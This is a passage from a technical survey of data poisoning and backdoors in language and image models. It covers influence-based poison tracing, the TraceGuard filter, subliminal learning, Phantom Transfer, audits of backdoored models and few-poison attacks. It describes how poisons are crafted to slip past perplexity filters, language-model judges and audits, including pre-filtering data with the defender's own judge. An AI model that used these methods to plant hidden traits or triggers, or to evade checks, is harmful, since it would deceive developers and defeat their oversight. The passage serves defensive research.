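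*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses the gradient of every training passage into a shorter list of numbers and stores it. The researchers used it to trace the factual predictions of a model with 8 billion parameters through all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of its pretraining data. Earlier methods first narrowed the candidates by searching for shared words, which could miss poisons like those of Wallace and colleagues because they never mention the trigger phrase. The resources TrackStar needs grow in proportion to the size of the model and of the corpus.

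An attack on web data has to survive the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to its pretraining data. The researchers first compared estimators on a small language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. Ignoring the attention layers cut the running time of the influence estimates from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, but lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52. They suggest accepting this loss of accuracy to save time on large models.

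### When the defender has seen the attack work

Influence is always measured for a particular model behaviour. A defender who has seen the model misclassify a stop sign can use that stop sign as $z'$ and look for the training examples that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that the usual influence estimators were bad at tracing poisons even in a very easy case. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks classified every test zero as an airplane. None of the four estimators they tried, including TracIn and influence functions, consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

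The zeros scored low because the networks learned them so easily. Once a network fits an example well, its loss and gradient are small, and all four estimators multiply by the gradient or a part of it. Poisons that reinforce one another tend to have a low loss for the same reason. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divided each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts:

$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(z', \theta_i)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta_i)\rVert\, \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(z', \theta_i)\rVert}$$

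With this correction, the planted zeros consistently ranked highest. The researchers then tested four published attacks. They started from one input that the attack had changed, then repeatedly removed the most influential training examples and retrained until the model no longer gave the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Poisons | Success before | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
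| Backdoor in spoken digits | 30 per digit | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in photographs | 150 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Targeted attack on film reviews | 50 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label attack on photographs | 50 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The process continues until the chosen input gets a different answer, so the number of clean examples removed along the way is a better test than the changed answer. That number was very small, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. For the two backdoors, the researchers also tested other inputs containing the trigger, and the attack's success rate on them fell to 4.7% for speech and 11.9% for photographs.

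Against Wallace and colleagues' attack on film reviews, testing for influence found nearly all of the poisons while removing about one clean review in 5,000. Ranking by perplexity did much worse, but it requires no knowledge of the attack. The defender in the influence test had more to go on, starting with a sentence that the model was known to get wrong.

### Finding the target

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried to relax that requirement. Their framework, FIT, computes the influence of every training example on each test input that the defender is worried about. For most inputs, the influence values follow a bell-shaped curve. For an attacked input, the poisons form an extra group at the top, because a few examples had to outweigh everything else the model had learned. FIT ranks the inputs by how far their top values lie from the median.

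This worked almost perfectly for both backdoors and the film reviews. For the clean-label attack, the attacked photograph came first about three times in four. But the list has to include an attacked input, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write. The defender may have to wait until an attacker uses one.

FIT can also miss an attack with very few poisons, because it looks for a group of influential examples and not just one or two. It can fail when poisons make up something like 10% of the data, because they are then too common to be outliers. And it fails if the poisons are no more influential than clean examples, as with the 100 extra measurements of $10$.

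To test an informed attacker, Hammoudeh and Lowd changed the clean-label attack so that it also minimised an estimate of GAS. The score for ranking poisons, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Removing between 17.5% and 85% of the poisons, depending on the pair of classes, was enough to correct the model's answer. The attacker could only approximate GAS, using four checkpoints, because an exact calculation would have to account for how each change to a poison alters all of training. An attacker with a better approximation might lower the score further.

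### Tracing an attack after the fact

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *Poison Forensics* for investigating attacks that have already succeeded. They assume that new attacks will keep breaking defences and that victims will then need to find out where the attack came from. The method clusters the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters and tests whether the misclassification under investigation depends on a cluster. It then discards the unrelated clusters and repeats the process on the rest.

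Testing whole clusters avoids the problem that removing any single poison may not stop the attack. Shan and colleagues report that, across the attacks they tried, over 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisons, and that it found over 96.8% of all poisons. It also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, by Jia and colleagues, applies the same idea to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The method identifies malicious participants rather than individual poisoned examples. It too begins only after someone has found a misclassified input.

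Finding most of the poisons may not be enough to repair the model. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that retraining without the identified poisons can restore the backdoor, because the undiscovered ones are still in the data. If an attacker planted 250 poisons, finding 96.8% of them would leave eight. Whether eight can restore the backdoor depends on the attack, so the defender has to test the retrained model on the input that revealed the problem.

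### When nobody has seen anything wrong

A developer who is cleaning data before release usually has no misclassified input to explain. One substitute is self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. In the formula above, this means setting $z' = z$:

$$I(z, z) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

A high self-influence value means that the model could not have predicted the example well without training on it. Self-influence is good at finding random label errors. Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, and checking emails in order of self-influence revealed the errors faster than checking them in order of loss. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top 20% of their ranking, while influence functions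 found fewer than half.

In the one-parameter model, self-influence is $(x - \hat\theta)^2 / n$, the squared distance from the mean divided by a constant. This is essentially the crude outlier score that failed against the face-recognition attacks of Chen, Liu and colleagues. In TracIn, self-influence is the sum of the squared lengths of the example's gradients, each multiplied by the step size, so it is higher for examples that are hard for the model to fit.

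Poisons that support one another are often easy to fit. In the experiment with handwritten zeros, the poisons generally had losses several orders of magnitude lower than the photographs did. In the speech data, Hammoudeh and Lowd found clean recordings with larger gradients than any of the poisons. A lone poison with a false label may well score high, since nothing else in the data helps the model fit it, but an attacker can avoid that by planting several similar ones. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also repeats a warning that TracIn overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients.

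Genuine examples can have unusually large influence just because they are rare. Koh and Liang trained a model on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 children who had not, so three of the four left had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. When they measured how much each training record contributed to one of these errors, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

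All four records were genuine. A filter that removed them as suspiciously influential would leave the model with no data on children. The problem was the 20 missing records, which searching the remaining data could not recover.

A defender could look for influential groups instead. A group's TracIn score is the sum of its examples' scores, but the defender has to know which examples belong together, and even a small dataset has far too many possible groups to try them all.

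### Searching for what the poisons share

TraceGuard, the image-and-text filter of Li and colleagues, tries to find the group of poisoned examples from patterns in the data. It runs before training, so it cannot use gradients or the trained model's misbehaviour.

The argument for it starts from the attack as a whole. Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds only if the poisons raise $J$ by at least $\kappa$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the data that is poison and $A$ the set of patterns that poisons have in common, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase. Influence analysis gives

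$$\Delta J = R + \varepsilon \sum_{a \in A} I(a)$$

where $I(a)$ is the contribution from poisons with pattern $a$, and $R$ collects interactions and approximation errors. The largest contribution must be at least as large as the average one, so in a successful attack

$$\max_{a \in A} I(a) \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\varepsilon\, |A|}$$

If $|R|$ is smaller than $\kappa$, at least one shared pattern must push the model towards the attacker's goal. The pattern's contribution depends on how many poisons have it and on whether their gradients reinforce one another or cancel out.

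The argument is sound within limits, but it leaves the attacker some room. Spreading the attack over more patterns increases $|A|$ and reduces how much any one pattern must contribute. The condition on $R$ may also fail, because poisons can interact in ways that a first-order approximation misses. Most importantly, the bound concerns an effect on training, so a defender who hasn't trained the model can only look for likely traces of that effect.

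Li and colleagues look for these traces with six measurements, all based on representations from publicly available models. Some compare an example's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts, which may be very different if a poison pairs pictures of one thing with descriptions of another. Others detect phrases that recur throughout the corpus, or whose deletion makes a text fit its image's neighbours better. The filter ranks the examples in five ways, identifies those near the top of several rankings, and sets the number to remove according to how the rankings agree.

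TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and an average of 5.4% of the clean examples across the 19 attack configurations. The best of three other filters removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples. In models trained on the filtered data, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17.

The choice of examples mattered as well as the number. Against BadCLIP++, TraceGuard left the attack with a success rate of 4%, while removing the same number of examples at random left it at 89%. But the filter removed 91% of the poisons from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP without weakening it. In a separate control, the researchers removed only the poisons that the filter had found, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the remaining 9% of the poisons as well reduced this to 1.6%, which shows that those few could sustain most of the attack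 by themselves.

It is also unclear how closely the six measurements track influence. Li and colleagues compared them with gradient-based estimates for three attacks. The correlations reached 0.76 for one attack but were between -0.05 and 0.26 for Text-Guided Backdoor, even though the filter stopped that attack almost completely. The filter may sometimes succeed by detecting something that accompanies the attack but isn't essential to it, which an attacker could easily change. That would fit the earlier result that varying the wording of Text-Guided Backdoor hid most of its poisons.

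The results depend heavily on which public model supplies the representations. The next table gives the share of poisons removed with the default model and four alternatives. The last row averages all 19 configurations.

| Attack | Default (CLIP ViT-B/32) | CLIP RN50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 100% | 1% | 62% | 10% |
| C² Attack | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
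| MP-Nav | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 98% | 67% | 72% | 63% | 28% |

The researchers used the same filter settings throughout, and those settings evidently suit the default model best. A defender has no poisons to test with, so they can't check whether another model would need different settings.

Attacks in the same dataset can also hide one another. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of poisons from four attacks, TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poisons from three of them but less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. It had caught all BadCLIP++ poisons when that was the only attack.

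When run on unpoisoned data from one source at a time, TraceGuard still removed 5 to 10% of the examples. From an unpoisoned mixture of four sources it removed 20%, ranging from 6% of the examples from one source to 41% of those from another. Ordinary captions also repeat phrases and pair similar pictures with different descriptions, so a shared pattern does not prove that anyone planted it.

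## Poisons that read as normal text

Semantic poisoning leaves fewer anomalies for a filter such as TraceGuard to detect, because it works through the meaning or style of natural content rather than an unusual pattern. The poisoned text looks to a reader like a plausible document or a sensible answer.

Semantic poisons take several forms:

- **Fluent false statements** teach the model something untrue, such as a wrong fact about a medicine. The prose is normal, but the claim is false.
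- **Natural triggers** tie a behaviour to a topic, name or kind of request that real users also employ. The film and phone names used by Wallace and colleagues are examples.
- **Harmless text that changes a model's character** contains no false claim and no bad advice. The model still acquires an opinion or persona, either because it generalises from what the examples say or because their wording carries faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them.

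### False statements in good prose

Perplexity filters can catch garbled poisons like those of Wallace and colleagues, but attackers can now have a language model write fluent ones. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how fluent poisons affect perplexity filters. They studied agents that search the web and write reports, so their poisons entered the model's input rather than its training data. Adding about 13 words to the search snippet of one frequently retrieved page led three agents to mention a fictitious product or service in 22 to 37% of their reports.

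The researchers compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 genuine ones of similar length. The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity on average, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would tend to keep the poison and remove real users' comments. Discarding unusually fluent text instead would not work well either, because the best of three fluency measures gave an AUROC of 0.675. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

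A false claim can be checked against the facts even when it reads as normal text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training corpus with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more harmful medical text but did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful completions as 4.8%.

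Alber and colleagues' defence compares the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, so good prose does not help a false claim pass. The defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about 81% of what it flagged was harmful.

The defence screens what the model writes, so the poisons stay in the training data and someone has to keep checking the answers. Using it on the training data instead could flag honest documents, since these often repeat a false claim to refute it and may report new discoveries that are missing from the database. Most subjects also have no database as reliable as those in medicine.

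### Ordinary requests as triggers

A poison that contains no false claim would pass a fact check. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users. One user is an attacker who wants the finished model to reveal the questions other users contributed.

The attacker submits exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a certain topic and receives an ordinary mathematics question. Training on these exchanges makes the model more likely to answer similar requests with questions from its training data, including questions the attacker has never seen. With 100 poisons added to 5,040 benign examples, one model reproduced 8.4% of the other users' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without them.

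The researchers tried three text anomaly detectors, each on the requests alone, the responses alone and the two together. They also used a language model to rate the quality of each example. Five of these ten filter settings found no poisons. The language model found 4% of the poisons, and its flags were slightly less accurate than random ones.

A detector applied to the responses did best, finding 39% of the poisons while flagging about 2% of the data, which is roughly 19 times better than chance. It probably would not have stopped the attack, though, because 50 poisons worked about as well as 100 on the model described above.

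The published detection rates suggest that the 100 poisons used only about five different requests, each repeated some 20 times. This repetition may have been an easy clue, but the researchers removed duplicates before running the detectors, so no detector could use it. An attacker who expected a search for duplicates could vary the wording.

### Harmless facts that add up

In these attacks, at least one part of the unwanted behaviour appears in the data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a model can learn unwanted behaviour even when no part of it appears in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model on biographical details that fit Hitler but were individually harmless and did not identify him. The model then adopted a Hitler persona in its other answers.

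They also introduced inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. In one experiment, they trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the later films. When a prompt said it was the year of the first film, in which the character is a villain, the model adopted the villain's goals. The training data contained neither that year nor those goals, so a search for suspicious triggers or harmful answers would have found nothing.

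A reader who sees all the biographical details together may still recognise whom they describe. In subliminal learning, even that is not possible.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that have nothing to do with the trait. The first model, the teacher, has a trait such as a fondness for cats and generates the data, often just lists of numbers. The researchers delete anything that is not a correctly formatted number and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

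A short calculation shows how this can happen when both models start from the same parameters $\theta$. Suppose a small change $d$ gave the teacher its trait, so its parameters are $\theta + d$. The student trains to match the teacher's output on some input $x$, with half the squared error as its loss. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on $x$ with respect to its parameters. The two models' outputs differ by about $Jd$, so a training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by about $\eta J^{\top} J d$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

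$$(\eta J^{\top} J d) \cdot d = \eta \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So to a first approximation, the step never points away from the change that produced the trait, whatever $x$ is about. If the models started from different parameters, $d$ would have no particular meaning for the student.

In many experiments, the teacher gets its trait from a written instruction instead of training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work showing that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. It also reports that the trait passes to the student mainly through a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have predicted differently, and that leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer.

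Traits can pass between models through ordinary text, not only through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model wrote faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. Training on them raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks also transferred, although the effect depended on the exact set-up.

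Subliminal learning is often fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined the role of LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

In LoRA, the rank $r$ limits how complex the added part can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. In one test, a model without extra training named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and mostly disappeared when the background instructions differed between training and testing.

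Some defences against subliminal learning look promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on its intended task. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC above 0.99 for traits tied to particular words. According to that paper, the remaining risk is conditional behaviour that the model stores elsewhere, where a backdoor might be.

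A third approach examines the training data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the gradients of some subliminal data correlate with the vector that gave the teacher its trait. But a defender would need some idea of the trait to know which vector to compare the gradients with.

### Phantom Transfer

The original form of subliminal learning uses lists of numbers, which are unusual training data, and it largely fails when the teacher and student are different models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed an attack without these limits. They told a teacher model to love a certain person, country or religion, and had it answer everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using about 100 search patterns and a language model that knew about the attack.

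The remaining data looked like examples for teaching a model to be concise. In the set that favoured the United Kingdom, one answer correctly converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Another defined an API as "A software intermediary."

The prompts came from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions. The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both teachers also served as students, along with the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and the open model OLMo-2-13B. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers measured success by asking each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counting how often it named the target.

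The attack succeeded 51% of the time on average with data from Gemma-3 and 37% with data from GPT-4.1. The rate was below 1% when students trained on answers that the same teachers wrote without the instruction. Results varied widely. Gemma-3 students named Reagan 92% of the time, but GPT-4.1 produced no Stalin dataset that worked on any student. In a later test with three more students, success rates ranged from 6% to 96%.

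In a further experiment with 30 public figures, the attack's success varied by target, although the paper's abstract describes it as working regardless of the target. On the largest of three Gemma-3 student models, with 27 billion parameters, the share of answers naming the target rose by more than 10 percentage points for ten of the figures and did not rise for seven.

Nobody knows exactly how the trait passes from teacher to student. It passes between unrelated models, so a shared starting point cannot fully explain it. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar links between topics and ways of writing. For instance, a teacher model biased toward the United Kingdom may give tea as an example of a liquid. One of the filters caught that answer, but subtler ones may get through.

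The attack was more effective when open-ended prompts left the teacher more choice, which fits this explanation. It is harder to explain why the attack was less effective with datasets the researchers made by adding a vector to the teacher's activations. The answers in those datasets openly praised the target, but their success rate was at most 26%, lower than that of the disguised answers.

### Filters that caught older attacks

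Draganov and colleagues tested a filter that flags unusually frequent words and a judge based on the language model GPT-5.1-mini. In the stronger version of each, the defender had information that no real defender would have. The word filter could compare the poisoned data with clean answers from the same teacher. The judge received the names of the target and the teacher, along with a description of how the attack worked.

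The next table shows the share of poisons each filter removed. The test on the inserted trigger word used the weaker versions, and the other tests used the stronger ones.

| Poisoned data | Word filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an inserted trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Details that fit Hitler | 100% | 100% |
| Answers naming Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Two attacks that hide answers in coded wording | Not tested | 100% |
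| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The researchers set the word filter to flag about 5% of clean data, so against Phantom Transfer it did no better than random removal. The judge's successes on the older attacks show that it could apply a description of an attack. The researchers used the larger GPT-5 as the judge for the coded wording.

The judge scored low against Phantom Transfer because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to filter the dataset while making it. They ran it three times on each answer, with instructions similar to the defender's, and deleted every answer it rated as even slightly suspicious. A real attacker could do this too, so the result is relevant to defenders whose judge is also available to attackers. It does not show that a stronger judge would miss the poisons.

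An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits. The poison classifier was trained on labelled poisons from the same four attacks. For paraphrasing, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer. The researchers also trained student models on the filtered data. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 Mini trained on data from Gemma-3.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
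|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Judge told about the attack | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Poison classifier | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

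Each figure comes from a single trained model and 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Paraphrasing was the most effective of the defences tested on all four students, lowering the average success rate to 36%, compared with 56% for random removal. The trait therefore does not depend entirely on the teacher's exact words. Some of it may come from what the teacher mentions, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

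### A dataset with no clean majority

The failure of the four representation-based filters is much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Every example in these datasets was a poison, so the filters had no clean majority to compare with. Removing the strangest examples left a slightly smaller dataset that was still all poison. The tests therefore didn't measure whether these filters could find a few such poisons in a mostly clean dataset.

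The filters also used representations from a general-purpose sentence model rather than from the model trained on the suspect data. Those representations summarise what a sentence means, so they are poorly suited to detecting poisons whose meaning is harmless.

The poison classifier provides better evidence about the individual answers. It sorted them into five equally common groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right 40% of the time, twice as often as guessing. The answers therefore contain some sign of their target, but usually a weak one. The classifier recognised the Stalin data best and stopped only that attack. A real defender would not have thousands of labelled poisons to train it on.

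Phantom Transfer also requires much more poison than many other attacks. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoning rate, not the number of poisons. A dataset with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 poisons were enough. Someone who can add only a few hundred pages to a web crawl could not use Phantom Transfer in its tested form. The attack suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset or controls the model that writes one. Adding clean examples would weaken it, but the defender would need a lot of data from a trusted source.

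The poisoned models also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and 23 to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. With data from GPT-4.1, the drop was smaller, from 70% to between 56 and 63%. A developer might notice such a drop but, without a clean version of the dataset for comparison, blame it on the short answers.

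Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned the open models with LoRA, but Nief and colleagues found that ordinary subliminal learning disappears when all the weights are trained. Phantom Transfer may work differently, but nobody has reported testing it that way. Draganov and colleagues also did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisons, although they thought the examples looked harmless.

### Auditing the trained models

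A developer who cannot find the poisons can still audit the trained model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models with a hidden preference for Reagan. They asked each model directly about its favourite things and its loyalties. They had models complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to", which was possible only with the open models. They also used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the audited model and another assesses the conversation.

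They ran the same audits on models with a backdoor. To plant it, they instructed Gemma-3 to love Reagan while it rephrased the prompts and then, separately, to love Catholicism while it wrote the answers. These examples made up half of the final dataset, and the other half was clean. The trained models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. The trigger was therefore a topic, and questions that mentioned the United States also activated it to some extent. The backdoor survived both paraphrasing and a judge that knew about the attack.

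The table shows how often GPT-5, acting as the judge, concluded from a model's answers that something was wrong with it.

| Model | Plain attack, direct questions | Plain attack, unfinished sentences | Backdoor, direct questions | Backdoor, unfinished sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
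| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions exposed the plain attack every time, probably because the preference was always active. They did much worse on three of the four backdoored models, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to mention it. The fourth, a Gemma-3 model, still aroused suspicion in 80% of the audits. Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a backdoor. The only control was a Gemma-3 model, so some of the differences between it and the other models may come from the models themselves rather than the poison.

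An audit can also raise suspicion without identifying the problem. In direct-questioning audits of the plain attack, the judge identified a steered preference in at most 60% of cases for any model, and in none for OLMo-2. For the backdoored models, the judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. A developer would know that something had gone wrong during fine-tuning, but not what the model had learned or which of the 50,000 examples were responsible.

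## Attacks that use very few poisons

Many backdoors need far less poison than Phantom Transfer does. In sparse poisoning, an attacker plants poisoned items that make up a tiny share of the training data, often a few hundred, and a filter has to find them among the clean ones.

The poison count $m$ is the number of poisons, and the poisoning rate $\varepsilon = m/n$ is their share of all $n$ training examples. A larger corpus protects against an attack that needs a certain rate, because the attacker has to plant more poisons. It gives no such protection when the attack needs a certain count, and it makes the poisons harder to find.

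Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to attack a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. They note that earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker would poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length they used.

### When clean data dilutes an attack

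The one-parameter model used earlier to explain influence also shows how genuine data dilutes a fixed number of poisons. Among 95 genuine measurements of 0, five poisoned measurements of 20 raised the average to 1 and the loss on a genuine measurement to 0.5. Among 995 genuine measurements, the same five poisons raise the average only to 0.1 and the loss to 0.005. Reducing the poisoning rate tenfold therefore reduces the loss a hundredfold.

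Now give the model a second parameter $\phi$, which it adds to its prediction only when the input contains a trigger. The genuine measurements don't contain the trigger, so they have no effect on $\phi$. Suppose the first parameter stays at 0 and training takes one step of size $\eta$ for each example. Each poison then closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between $\phi$ and 20, so after $m$ poisons

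$$\phi = 20\,\big(1 - (1-\eta)^m\big)$$

This formula does not include the size of the dataset, so with $\eta = 0.01$, 69 poisons bring $\phi$ halfway to 20 whether there are a hundred clean examples or a billion.

This is oversimplified, because real networks have no parameter reserved for a trigger. But it suggests that the number of poisons should matter for behaviour tied to something rare in clean data, while their share of the training data should matter for behaviour that clean data also shape.

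Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage of the second kind. They pretrained language models on text with different shares of corruption and compared each with a matching clean model. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and the length of training. For any positive $a$, adding clean data reduces the damage. Smooth models generally give $a = 2$, as in the averaging example, because the loss is flat at its minimum and a small shift in the parameters barely raises it. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues propose that rare examples, which carry much of the useful signal in language, cause the difference.

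### From image captions to web pages

Models that learn to match images with captions provided an early sign that a few poisons might be enough. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked such models by poisoning a training set of 3 million captioned images. With 300 poisons, or 0.01% of the data, they planted a backdoor triggered by adding a small patch to an image. They needed only three poisons to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

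The $60 domain purchase that Carlini and colleagues described in 2023 would cover 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of a dataset of 400 million. If the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images regardless of dataset size, 300 of those would be enough.

The difference is just as large for their other method, editing Wikipedia before a snapshot. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Even rewriting every article would not give an attacker 0.1% of the documents, but an attacker who needed only 250 documents would have millions of articles to choose from.

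### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test attacks that use few poisons. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and text amount, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

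The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisons, the average increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 poisons never produced a working backdoor.

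The 250 poisons contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was similar but not identical across model sizes. In curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisons raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 poisons, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

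Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might cancel out the dilution from their larger datasets. The runs with half and twice the usual text help separate the two effects, because they change the amount of clean data but not the model. In those runs, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisons, so clean data by itself made little difference over a fourfold range.

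The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack worked about equally often on models that had seen the same number of poisons, whatever the poisoning rate. Packing many poisons into each training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, as in the two-parameter example.

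### Fine-tuning

An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data needs even fewer poisons. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisons the attack needed.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisons. Ninety poisons are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

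The researchers then searched for formulas that fit the results. For the Llama model, they found

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

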